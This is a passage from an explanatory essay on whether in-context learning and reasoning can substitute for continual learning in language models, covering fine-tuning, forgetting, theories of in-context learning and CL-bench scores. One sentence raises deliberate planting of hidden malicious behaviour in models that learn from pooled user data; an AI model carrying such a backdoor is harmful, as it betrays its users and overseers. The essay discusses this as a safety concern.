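# Can in-context learning and inference-time compute replace continual learning?

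## Three ways a language model can adapt: weights, context and reasoning

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after a system has gone into use. People do this without trying. A new employee who makes a mistake in her first week, for example, has usually stopped making it by the third. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, mostly do not learn this way, because developers train them and then leave them unchanged while customers use them. A model can still adapt by drawing on new material that arrives with a request (in-context learning) or by using more computation to work out an answer (inference-time compute, or inference compute). AI researchers disagree about how far these two methods can replace learning that changes the model itself.

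A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and fixed rules for combining them with an input. Each weight sets how strongly one unit of the model's neural network influences another. The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds the model text, compares its prediction with the words that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve that prediction. After trillions of these comparisons, the weights encode grammar, facts, programming and much else.

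The model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word. One run of the network, called a forward pass, turns the text so far into a prediction of the next token. Software picks a token from that prediction, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a reply of 300 tokens takes about 300 passes, none of which changes the weights.

The context window is the text a model can take into account at once, including the instructions, the conversation so far, any attached documents and the model's own output. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token in the chain becomes input for generating later tokens, so a longer chain gives the model more computation and more room for intermediate results.

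Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, shows all three parts. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of vendors' specifications, its training data stop in June 2026, its context window holds a million tokens (roughly a dozen novels), and users cannot switch its reasoning off. Anthropic will not retire it before November 2027, when its built-in knowledge will be 17 months old. Also on 9 November, Meta announced a million-token window for even its smallest model, as ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) reported.

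### A correction on Monday

Suppose a building society uses an assistant to draft its newsletter. On Monday an editor tells it to write "members" instead of "customers" and never to open a paragraph with a date. The drafts improve for the rest of that conversation because the corrections are in the context window, which the model processes every time it writes. On Friday a colleague starts a new conversation, which doesn't include the corrections, and "customers" reappears in the draft. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories.

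One remedy is to change the weights by training the existing model further, which is called fine-tuning. Someone has to turn the corrections into training examples, perhaps a few hundred newsletter passages in the right style, and train the model on them. They then have to test that the new version still does everything else, and send the society's requests to it. The assistant will then write "members" in every later conversation without a reminder in its context. If other firms share the same weights, the change may affect them too, and the assistant may start calling a bakery's customers "members".

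Rereading leaves the weights unchanged. The editor pastes Monday's corrections into Friday's request, or software adds them from a file of notes about the user or by searching old conversations. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI publication Transformer, describes Claude's memory of its users as a separate database that the model can consult like an attached file. The file remains after the conversation ends. A person or software must have saved the correction, the search must find it, and the model must apply it. Every new conversation also uses tokens to process the correction again.

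Now suppose that Friday's conversation contains no trace of the corrections, but the model reasons for longer. It may work out from its training that building societies belong to their members, and so choose the right word. It can't work out the rule about dates, because that is one office's preference, and reasoning can't recover a fact that the weights and the context neither contain nor imply. The chain of thought is also lost when the conversation ends, unless somebody saves it so that a model can reread it or be trained on it.

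### Two senses of continual learning

Broadly, continual learning is any update during deployment that persists and makes the system better. The update can be to the model's weights, a file of notes, the tools the model can call (such as a small program left over from an earlier task), or the software that decides when to run the model and on what. In the narrow sense, only changes to the weights count. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel defines it narrowly, as the model's weights "getting updated from deployment".

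Some disagreements in this field come from mixing the two senses of "learning". An assistant that gets Friday's newsletter right because it consulted its notes has learned in the broad sense. Transformer equates learning with changes to the weights and concludes that Claude, with its stored notes, cannot learn from its mistakes. People could agree on everything the assistant wrote and still disagree about whether it had learned.

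Forecasts have the same problem. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, and whether he was right depends partly on whether a good memory file counts as continual learning. Patel's (2025) forecast is easier to judge because it describes a specific result, an AI video editor that after six months understands his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. A system with fixed weights and very good notes could in principle achieve that.

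The choice of definition reflects a real disagreement about whether notes can ever produce that result. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation as a working substitute. Steven Byrnes, in the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, denies that notes in context are adequate for what he calls "real" continual learning. The broad sense is the better default for examining this dispute because it does not settle the answer by definition. The narrow sense can be called "continual learning in the weights".

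### Why developers do not retrain every day

Fine-tuning could fix the newsletter permanently, but the oldest obstacle to running it every night on the day's corrections is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network is trained on something new. A network uses the same weights for many skills. Training on newsletters changes whichever weights reduce the error on newsletters, including some that may also matter for writing French. Because the newsletter examples don't test French, the training error doesn't reflect the damage.

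Researchers noticed this in very small networks more than 35 years ago. The usual remedy is to mix old material in with the new, so that training still covers the earlier skills. Storing the old material looked impractical as the number of tasks grew, so researchers also tried keeping the most important weights nearly unchanged.

Researchers disagree about how serious a problem forgetting still is. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen (2026) argues that the field spent years on a difficulty that scale and pretraining (the first, broad stage of training on huge quantities of text) have since much reduced. He cites findings that wider networks forget less on sequences of image tasks, partly because the adjustments for different tasks overlap less. He also notes that pretrained models forget less than models trained from scratch, and that this benefit grows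 with model size. Even when performance on an old task collapses, the network's internal layers often still carry the relevant information, and retraining the output layers can recover it.

He also points out that developers put a language model through several very different stages of training in a row, which would not work at all if each stage wiped out the one before. Transformer is more pessimistic, arguing that forgetting is as inevitable in modern language models as it ever was and that some evidence suggests larger models may forget more.

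Lampinen's argument from practice is persuasive for large training stages with curated data and staff watching the results. A nightly update on whatever users typed is a harsher test, and he does not claim that forgetting has gone away. He thinks the bigger weakness now is that language models gain less than one might hope from the vast number of tasks they have already seen, whereas a mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster. Models can often learn a new task well in context, but no general method exists for carrying that knowledge beyond that context.

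A second difficulty is that feedback is scarce and often poor. The editor made only two corrections on Monday, either of which may have been wrong, and she did not grade the rest of the draft. A single sentence of correction in the context is enough to change the model's next paragraph, while training usually needs many examples for a comparable effect.

Patel gives a rough measure of the contrast, using Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. Each token in the context window adds 320 kilobytes to the model's working memory. The weights can hold only 0.075 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens the model was trained on, about 35 million times less. These figures measure storage, and much of the working memory may be redundant, so they do not show that the model knows 35 million times more about what is in its context. But long contexts do need a lot of memory. A million tokens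 would fill 320 gigabytes, more than twice the space the weights take up.

The systems that do learn online get round the shortage by pooling data from many users. Patel's example is Cursor's Tab model, which suggests edits to programmers and trains on more than 400 million requests a day, always to predict which edits people accept. Pooling works for habits that millions of programmers share, but it doesn't help a model learn a rule that only one building society follows.

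Pooling can also expose private data. If Monday's draft mentions an interest rate that the society has not announced yet, weights trained on it may reveal the rate to somebody else. Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, asks how a developer would stop people from deliberately planting hidden malicious behaviour in a model that learns from everybody. Safety testing gets harder too, since, as the keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) pointed out, many methods of evaluating and aligning models assume a single, unchanging base model.

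Giving each customer a private set of weights would avoid the pooling but use chips less efficiently. A chip has to fetch the weights from memory for every forward pass, and it can share one fetch among all the conversations that use the same weights. Patel estimates that it takes more than 2,400 simultaneous conversations to efficiently run DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model. By his rough estimate, one person alone on a private copy might use computing power a hundred times less efficiently.

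That penalty applies to complete copies. Developers can instead train a small set of extra weights, called a low-rank adapter, on top of a shared model that stays frozen. One adapter takes about as much memory as a short phone video. Transformer describes adapters as good for small adjustments but inadequate for large new skills. House style looks like a small adjustment, so the lack of a convenient service to collect the corrections, train on them and check the result may be a bigger obstacle for the newsletter than the cost of the weights.

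### Patel's saxophone

Patel's essay of June 2025 is the best-known argument that fixed weights are a serious handicap. By his own estimate, he had spent more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his podcast, to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs, but his main complaint was that they never improved. He argued that human editors become valuable by noticing their failures and picking up small improvements as they practise, and that users have no way to teach a model like this.

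Patel illustrated the point with an imagined saxophone lesson. A student tries the instrument once, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. Patel wrote that nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became, but that users can teach a model only through written instructions.

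He accepted that models learn within a conversation. When he was writing an essay with one and replaced its bad paragraphs with his own, it began to make good suggestions after about four paragraphs. But he objected that all of this learning was lost when the session ended, and that a written summary was a poor way to save it. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, would sometimes undo an improvement that had taken a lot of work because the summary of the earlier session left out the reason for it.

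The analogy is strongest for skills that are hard to describe. Written notes can fully convey a rule like "never open a paragraph with a date", but almost nothing about the breath and lip pressure needed to play the saxophone. Editorial taste falls somewhere between the two, as does much office work. The students in the story are also complete beginners, whereas a language model has already had an enormous amount of relevant training. If its context window is large enough, the model can also reread the whole of Monday's session, including the editor's rewritten paragraphs, instead of relying on notes alone.

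Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on Patel's essay, shared much of Patel's outlook but doubted his diagnosis. He guessed that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts) would solve the podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet turned it into an easy-to-use feature. Models learn less from each example than people do and are worse at judging their own work, but he saw these as differences of degree that were already shrinking. He added that something other than learning on the job was holding models back in many useful tasks, including programming.

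Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person, for any white-collar work, by 2032. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he expected continual learning to improve gradually, as in-context learning had, rather than arrive in a single breakthrough. OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 that in-context learning could be powerful, and developers were still improving it five years later. Patel expected the first genuine version of continual learning in 2026 and human-level ability perhaps 5 to 10 years after that.

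By June 2026 he was also presenting, then rejecting, the opposing argument that if an employee needs six months to become useful, six months of experience might one day fit in the context window. Learning a date rule, an editor's taste or a saxophonist's embouchure would require very different things of that window and of the reasoning that uses it. Which kinds of learning can context and reasoning replace, for how long, and at what cost?

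## How a model learns from examples in its context window

When Friday's newsletter request includes Monday's corrections, the model has to write differently even though its weights haven't changed. It does this through attention, the part of the network that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers have two main explanations for how attention lets a model pick up a skill from a few examples. One is that the network carries out a small learning procedure on the examples. The other is that it recognizes which task from its training the examples match.

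### Attention as a weighted lookup

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. Each token enters as a vector (a list of numbers), and every layer revises the vectors. A typical layer has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

Attention works like a search. From each token's vector, an attention layer computes a query (the search term), a key (a label to match against search terms) and a value (the content under that label). To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token so far, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The dot product is large when the query and key match well. A function called softmax converts the dot products into positive weights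 that add up to one, and the layer blends the values using these weights. If two tokens have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and values of 10 and 20, the result is 11.

Queries, keys and values are activations, meaning intermediate results that the model computes from the text using weights fixed in training. Putting the instruction "write members, not customers" in a request adds new keys and values, so later lookups return something different. This explains how a model can retrieve an instruction, but working out a rule from examples and applying it to a new case takes more than retrieval.

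### A learning step in one layer

For a simple kind of problem, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single lookup can perform a step of learning. The problem is linear regression: given examples of an input x and an answer y, find the w for which w · x comes closest to y. A standard method is gradient descent, which developers also use to train language models. It starts with a guess, finds the direction in which changing w would reduce the error fastest, and moves w a little that way. The error over n examples is

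L(w) = (1/2n) Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and one step changes w by −(η/n) Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. If w starts at zero, the step takes it to (η/n) Σ yᵢ xᵢ. The prediction for a new input q is then

(η/n) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · q)

This formula is an attention lookup in which q is the query, each xᵢ is a key and each yᵢ is a value. It has no softmax, which makes it linear attention. A linear attention layer with the right weights therefore outputs the prediction that one step of training would have produced, even though no weight in the network has changed.

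Suppose the context contains the examples 1→2 and 2→4, the new input is 3, and η is 0.2. The query's scores with the two keys are 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6. Multiplying these by the values 2 and 4 gives 6 and 24, which add up to 30. The layer multiplies this sum by η/n, which is 0.1, and predicts 3. The rule is doubling, so the right answer is 6, and one step has moved the prediction halfway there from 0.

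A second layer can take another step because the first layer also performs the lookup for the examples themselves. The first layer predicts 1 for the input 1 and 2 for the input 2, then subtracts these predictions from the answers, leaving remainders of 1 and 2. The second layer repeats the lookup with those remainders as its values and adds 1.5 to the prediction.

| Layers so far | Left to explain in 1→2 | Left to explain in 2→4 | Prediction for 3 |
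|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 5.25 |

Ordinary gradient descent changes w. Here the weights stay the same, and each layer instead changes the network's internal copy of the data, which leads to the same predictions.

This construction proves only that suitable weights exist, so von Oswald and colleagues also tested whether training finds them. They trained single linear layers on random regression problems, mostly with ten examples each, then compared the layers' predictions on 10,000 new problems with those from one gradient step. The predictions were almost identical. After correcting for scale, they could even average the trained weights with the constructed ones without increasing the error. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a later, related proof by Ahn and colleagues (2023) that the best weights for such a layer carry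 out one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which can use different step sizes in different directions.

The trained layers also failed on the same kinds of inputs as a gradient step. Training had in effect set a learning rate for inputs of a certain size, and errors grew quickly on larger ones. In the doubling example, if the examples were 10→20 and 20→40 and η stayed at 0.2, the step would move w to 100 instead of 2, and the prediction for 3 would be 300.

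Small networks with softmax behaved similarly, though the match was less close, and adding feed-forward networks let the same mechanism fit curves as well as straight lines. All of these experiments used small transformers on simple regression problems, and von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

### Recognising a task from training

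A model may learn from examples in its prompt by recognizing a pattern it already picked up from the trillions of tokens it was trained on. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that documents have themes. Short biographies, for example, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out which theme, or concept, it is reading. When a prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian and then names Marie Curie, the model uses the same inference to identify the pattern of names and nationalities, and continues with "Polish".

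In this account, the model's prediction is an average over concepts:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

By Bayes' rule, the weight of each concept, p(concept | prompt), is proportional to its prior (how common it was in training) multiplied by how well it explains the prompt. Suppose a model's training documents followed only two rules, "add one" in 90 per cent of them and "double" in the other 10 per cent. The example 1→2 fits both rules, so the weights stay at 90 and 10. The example 2→4 rules out "add one", so the model answers 6 for an input of 3. This is the exact answer after two examples, whereas three gradient steps reached only 5.25.

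Xie and colleagues proved, for a simplified statistical model of text, that such predictions become optimal as examples accumulate, provided the right concept is among those used in training and is distinct enough from the others. On a small artificial dataset, both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network without attention, learned in context, so this ability doesn't seem to require attention. It depended crucially on the concepts in the training documents.

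The requirement that the right concept be in the training family is a serious restriction. Suppose the true rule is tripling, which never occurred in training, and the model gives "add one" and "double" equal priors. It also assumes the answers contain noise with a standard deviation of 1. After 1→3, 2→6 and 3→9, doubling fits badly but adding one fits worse, so the odds in favour of doubling are about 36,000 to one. The model is now almost certain of a wrong rule, and will answer 20 instead of 30 for an input of 10. Tripling fits every example perfectly, but its prior is zero, so no amount of evidence can raise its probability. Further examples only make the model more confident in doubling. With a prior of one in a million, tripling would have become the most probable rule at the fourth example, 4→12.

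The gradient layer, by contrast, can learn tripling. With the same η, the examples 1→3 and 2→6 move w to 1.5, then 2.25, and on towards 3. But the layer can represent only straight lines through zero, so it cannot learn squaring from 1→1, 2→4 and 3→9, however many steps it takes.

The two accounts are compatible, because gradient steps are one way a network could approximate Bayesian prediction. In the three settings examined in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), small models trained on a mixture of tasks came to behave like the best Bayesian predictor either for the exact tasks in training or for a wider family of tasks. In the toy example, a model that had learned the wider family might consider multiplication by any number, so it would give tripling some prior weight even if tripling had never occurred in training.

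The variety of the training data affects which strategy a model learns. In *Context and Diversity Matter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the next image seen by an agent moving through simulated mazes. One network trained on 128 mazes and another on 32,000, with the same total number of images. After 10,000 images of context, the 128-maze network scored 26.00 decibels for image quality (higher is better) in familiar mazes but 21.52 in new ones. The 32,000-maze network scored slightly lower in familiar mazes, at 25.05, but did almost as well in new ones, at 24.65.

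The broader strategy needs more context to work well. In a simpler test, networks had to predict the motion of a pole on a moving cart. A network trained on 8,000 versions of the task outperformed one trained on four only after more than ten steps of context.

### Context as a temporary change to the weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) draws a different comparison with training. After attention has combined information from the context, the feed-forward network multiplies the result by its own weights. Suppose it has a single weight, equal to 5, and attention passes it the number 2 without the context and 3 with it. With the context, the product is 5 × 3 = 15. Without the context, the network would produce the same result if its weight were 7.5, because 7.5 × 2 = 15. The context therefore has the same effect as adding 2.5 to the weight.

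For a full matrix of weights W, the smallest change with this effect is

ΔW = (W δ) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where a is the attention output without the context and δ is the difference the context makes to it. The change has rank one, which means that it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. In a matrix with a thousand rows and a thousand columns, 2,000 numbers determine all million entries. Dherin and colleagues extended the formula to a stack of layers and checked it in a ten-layer transformer trained on regression. The two calculations agreed to about a millionth.

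This update is only a mathematical equivalent of what the network does, and no computer carries it out. It also differs slightly from token to token, whereas fine-tuning makes one change that applies to every input. For another token, attention might pass on 4 without the context and 5 with it, and then the weight would have to rise from 5 to 6.25 instead of 7.5.

The equivalence holds for any text, and even for a network with random weights, so it isn't evidence that a model is learning anything. Dherin and colleagues describe the successive changes as gradient descent, but acknowledge that any sequence of additive changes can be written that way. Their experiments are better evidence. When they fine-tuned a small regression transformer on the same examples they gave it as context, both methods reduced the error at a similar rate, and the changes to the weights pointed in similar directions.

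They also fitted one fixed patch to the weight changes for up to 100 inputs. With enough inputs, the patch nearly reproduced the context's effect on new inputs too. If this worked in large language models, a developer could convert Monday's corrections into a small, reusable weight change without writing hundreds of newsletter passages to train on. So far the demonstration covers only one layer and linear regression. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extended the theory but left measurements on models trained on language to future work.

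### Tests on large pretrained models

Coin flips give a simple test of the Bayesian account. Someone who thinks every bias is equally likely and then sees eight heads in ten flips should put the chance of another head at 75 per cent. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) gave language models sequences of flips from biased coins. The models often started with poor priors, but as they saw more flips they adjusted their predictions broadly as Bayes' rule requires. The flips also outweighed explicit instructions about the coin's bias.

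Stricter tests have contradicted the Bayesian account. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the coin flips should not matter, so eight heads followed by two tails should lead to the same forecast as two tails followed by eight heads. *Position* (2026), a paper on coordinating AI agents, reports that Falck and colleagues (2024) found that language models violate this condition. They also violate a related one, that a forecast should not drift on average as the model generates further flips. So the models respond to evidence in roughly the right direction but do not follow Bayes' rule exactly.

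The most recent test compares the forward pass alone with reasoning. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) measured how models revise their probabilities in games of twenty questions and in an invented world of protein experiments, where the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. Without reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' rule. With reasoning, recent models calculated the correct probabilities exactly in the tractable cases and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could also run code, they came close to the correct probabilities even where no exact formula exists.

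A model that writes out Bayes' rule and does the arithmetic is using statistics much as a person with a calculator would, so its success is weak evidence of what attention does. Models' failures when they answer without reasoning suggest that a forward pass does Bayesian inference only roughly, at best. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model's stated probabilities may differ from the ones implicit in its predictions.

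Evidence on the gradient account from language models is more indirect. The sum in a linear attention layer runs over all the examples in the context, including those from other tasks. If the context gives examples of doubling and then of tripling, the sum moves the prediction towards multiplying by 2.5, and adding more examples of each rule doesn't correct this. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (Li, Ding and Hu, 2026) proves that this kind of interference occurs in a simplified one-layer transformer. Longer contexts reduce the random part of the error, but a part that depends on how much the tasks differ remains.

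They then tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model with 1.5 billion weights, on classifying text as positive or negative and sorting news by topic. With one sentiment example in the context, it classified sentiment correctly 93.4 per cent of the time. Adding one news example after it reduced sentiment accuracy to 47.2 per cent. With 19 examples of each task, adding the news examples still reduced it from 92.2 to 53.6 per cent. The sentiment examples stayed in the context window throughout, so the drop was not caused by losing them.

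This resembles the interference in the theory, but a simpler explanation is possible. Guessing between two labels would be right about half the time, so a score of 47.2 per cent may mean that the model sometimes answered with a news topic because it treated the latest examples as a guide to the current task. Clearer instructions might fix that. The practical risk for the newsletter assistant is much the same under either explanation, because corrections meant for one kind of document can affect another in the same conversation.

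### Limits on steps, hypotheses and storage

Three things limit what a network with fixed weights can learn from its context: how many learning steps it can take, which rules it can represent, and how much information its activations can hold.

If each layer performs one step, a network with 80 layers can take at most 80 steps in a forward pass. That is plenty for the doubling problem, where ten steps give 5.99. But suppose a problem has two inputs, one of which varies a tenth as much as the other. A learning rate that suits the larger input removes only 1 per cent of the error in the smaller one at each step, so about 45 per cent of it remains after 80 steps.

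Trained networks partly overcome this. The multi-layer networks that von Oswald and colleagues trained did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, because they also rescaled the data to even out such differences. But when inputs and answers arrived as separate tokens, as they do in ordinary text, a two-layer network performed only one gradient step, apparently because it used its first layer to join each input to its answer.

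The proofs about learning steps cover linear attention, and the measurements come from small networks trained on regression. It is still a conjecture that large language models use their layers to carry out learning steps, so nobody yet knows how many they take. A chain of thought adds forward passes, which give the model room for more steps.

More steps don't help if the network cannot represent the right rule. An ideal Bayesian predictor provably can't learn a rule to which it assigns zero prior probability, because the probability stays at zero whatever the evidence. Wang and colleagues derived a similar result for networks that predict an environment. If a network only recognises environments from its training, the upper bound on its error includes the mismatch between the new environment and the closest familiar one, and more context does not remove that term. If the network learns the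 environment from the context itself, the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the context's length, so quadrupling the context halves it. Because these are upper bounds, they don't establish that recognition must do badly, but the gap Wang and colleagues measured between familiar and new mazes fits the theory.

Nobody has mapped which patterns a large language model can learn from its context. The rule "Never open a paragraph with a date" combines ideas that appear all over the training data, so a model can almost certainly learn it. An editor's taste is a harder case. If a model still misses it after reading fifty of her edits, it may need more examples, or the network may be unable to represent the pattern, in which case more edits wouldn't help.

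The limit on storage is clearest in linear attention, which compresses the whole context into one table of fixed size. In the doubling example, the table is a single number, 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10. The examples 1→4 and 2→3 also give 10, so the layer stores the same table for both sets. Any table of fixed size and precision has this problem once contexts are long enough, because there are then more possible contexts than possible tables. Standard attention avoids this particular loss by keeping the keys and values of every token, which is why long contexts use so much memory.

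It is less certain how much a large model's activations can usefully hold. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* that a system with a frozen model and an external memory must either let the memory grow without limit or compress it and risk losing something important. The argument is plausible, but they don't prove or measure where the limit lies. The maze network trained on 32,000 mazes has a fixed-size memory, and it scored 24.66 in new mazes after 1,000 images and 24.65 after 10,000. Its memory may have been full, or there may have been nothing more to learn about the maze. Even if a model stores every token, attention must give enough weight to the right ones, and tests on long, unfamiliar material can measure how often it does.

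## How well models learn unfamiliar material from context

A document full of unfamiliar material is a harder test of in-context learning than the rule about dates. Suppose the building society launches a savings account with unusual terms and pastes all 20 pages into a request. The assistant has to learn the terms in one reading and apply them to members' questions.

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, built CL-bench to measure how well models learn unfamiliar material from context. Experts wrote 500 contexts, 1,899 tasks and 31,607 criteria for marking the answers. Each context and its tasks took them about 20 hours. CL-bench is separate from Continual Learning Bench, which tests improvement over a series of related tasks.

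To keep the material out of the models' training data, the experts invented some of it, such as the complete legal system of a fictional country. They altered other material, such as historical events or scientific definitions, and took the rest from obscure or very recent sources. To test whether models already knew the material, Dou and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a random 1,000 of the tasks without their contexts, and it solved 0.9 per cent. The input, including the context, averages about 10,400 tokens and never exceeds 65,000. All the necessary information is in the model's context window, so a wrong answer can't result from a failed search.

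### An electron in a magnetic field

One CL-bench context is a 1,000-row table of an electron's positions over time as it spirals through a magnetic field. The model must calculate the angle at which the electron entered the field, to three significant figures. The instructions also require the answer to name the method on its first line, justify its choices briefly and contain no small talk.

The electron's distance along the z axis grows almost in proportion to time, so the field must point along z. In the first time step, the electron moves about 127.5 micrometres along z and 64.9 micrometres across it, so its displacement is at an angle of arctan(64.9/127.5), or 27.0 degrees, to the z axis.

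GPT-5.2 gave that answer, but CL-bench counted the task as unsolved. Dou and colleagues fault the model on two of the experts' 13 criteria. It assumed that the field pointed along z without citing the evidence in the table, and it never stated the units of the position columns.

### Scores in February 2026

Ten leading models, with reasoning on, solved an average of 17.2 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5.1 did best, with 23.7 per cent. The table shows six of the ten and two kinds of error that Dou and colleagues counted in the failed answers. Ignoring the context means leaving out something in the document, and misusing it means applying the material wrongly. Many answers contained both.

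| Model | All tasks solved (%) | Discovery and simulation tasks solved (%) | Failed answers that ignored context (%) | Failed answers that misused context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7 | 18.1 | 55.3 | 61.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1 | 15.1 | 56.0 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1 | 11.7 | 59.3 | 65.4 |
| o3 | 17.8 | 13.7 | 59.7 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8 | 10.1 | 56.3 | 65.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2 | 8.0 | 66.1 | 60.0 |

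The stronger models tended to ignore the context less often, but each of the ten models misused it in at least 60 per cent of its failed answers. More capable models seem better at noticing the relevant facts, though even the best still have trouble applying them correctly.

These scores are old for this field, since all ten models came out at least eight months before Claude Fable 5.2. Newer models may well do better, but the February results show no trend to extrapolate. GPT-5.2 scored 5.6 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.1, and about the same as the older o3. Tencent keeps a public leaderboard, from which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, takes the figures for its chart.

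Longer reasoning helped only a little. GPT-5.1 solved 21.2 per cent of the tasks at its lowest reasoning effort and 23.7 per cent at its highest. Kimi K2 gained the most, at 5.7 points, while GPT-5.2 scored the same or lower in several subject areas. The benefit was larger for long contexts.

The models did worst in the category that Dou and colleagues call empirical discovery and simulation, solving 11.8 per cent of its tasks on average. They scored about six points higher in the other three categories, which give the model explicit knowledge, rules or procedures to apply. Dou and colleagues conclude that inferring a law from data is harder for models than applying one they have been given.

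The breakdown only partly supports this conclusion. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1 per cent of the tasks based on experimental data, which is better than its overall score. Observational data and simulated environments lowered the category's average more. GPT-5.1 solved 16.8 per cent of the tasks on observational data, and most models solved fewer than 11 per cent of those in simulated environments. Some tasks in the category involve no discovery. The electron problem requires a textbook formula, and another task only requires identifying the corporation that is mentioned repeatedly in a set of regulations. Scores also varied widely among the tasks about applying rules. Every model solved more than 29 per cent of those on laws and regulations, while most solved fewer than 15 per cent of those on invented mathematics.

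### All-or-nothing marking

A model solves a CL-bench task only if its answer meets every criterion, so a newsletter that follows 16 of 17 required style rules would score zero. Tencent Hunyuan's project documentation, *CL-bench*, also states that an empty answer scores zero and that only the final answer is graded, not the model's reasoning.

The average benchmark score of about 17 per cent is compatible with answers that are mostly right, because a model solves a task only if it meets every criterion, and the average task has 16.6 criteria. A model with a 90 per cent chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would solve about 17 per cent of the tasks (0.9 to the power of 16.6). With a 95 per cent chance, it would solve 43 per cent. In practice, a model that misreads a document will usually miss several criteria together, so the models probably met fewer than 90 per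 cent of the criteria.

Strict marking suits some of the tasks. A flight plan for a delivery drone is useless if it omits permission to enter the airspace. But a model is penalised just as heavily for leaving out the units of a column. Depending on the model, 33 to 46 per cent of failed answers contained a formatting error. An answer can contain more than one type of error, so it isn't clear from these figures how many failed on format alone.

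GPT-5.1 marked all the answers, including its own. Dou and colleagues had two other models mark answers, and both agreed with GPT-5.1 more than 90 per cent of the time. If they counted agreement task by task, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a judge that failed every answer would have agreed with GPT-5.1 about 83 per cent of the time. Human annotators checked 100 of GPT-5.1's judgments and found over 90 per cent of them accurate. The marking is therefore good enough to show that scores were low, but perhaps not to rank models two or three points apart.

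Dou and colleagues describe learning from context as something people do naturally, but no one has measured how many of these tasks people can solve. They explain that they didn't test people because the experts who wrote the material would have an unfair advantage and others might lack the background to follow it. They suggest giving newcomers to a field a fixed time to study each context. Until somebody does this, a score of 23.7 per cent doesn't show that models learn from documents less well than people do, since careful people might also make mistakes such as forgetting to state the units.

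### Longer contexts

Scores on CL-bench fell steeply as contexts got longer. Most models solved roughly 25 to 35 per cent of tasks with contexts of up to 4,000 tokens, but only 5 to 10 per cent of those with more than 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best on the longest contexts, solving 16.2 per cent of tasks. Even these contexts would fill only a few per cent of a million-token window.

Length may not be the whole cause, because the long contexts come with different tasks. Discovery and simulation tasks, for example, have the longest inputs, averaging 16,700 tokens, and the lowest scores. An experiment would have to vary only the amount of text within the same task to isolate the effect of length.

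Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, did this with invented languages that have a grammar but no meaning. In one, the smallest units are short runs of digits. One unit can be 31 or 123, another 65 or 645, and another 87 or 987. Rules determine which orders of units are allowed and combine the units into strings of about 50 tokens. For instance, 65 87 31 is a correct phrase, but 65 87 32 is not. A model can't have memorised the grammar because it is new, and the researchers can generate as many examples as they like.

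Each model received the same example strings either in its context or as fine-tuning data. The score is the chance that the model then assigns a higher probability to a random new correct string than to a random string with a single error. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect knowledge of the grammar scores 1.

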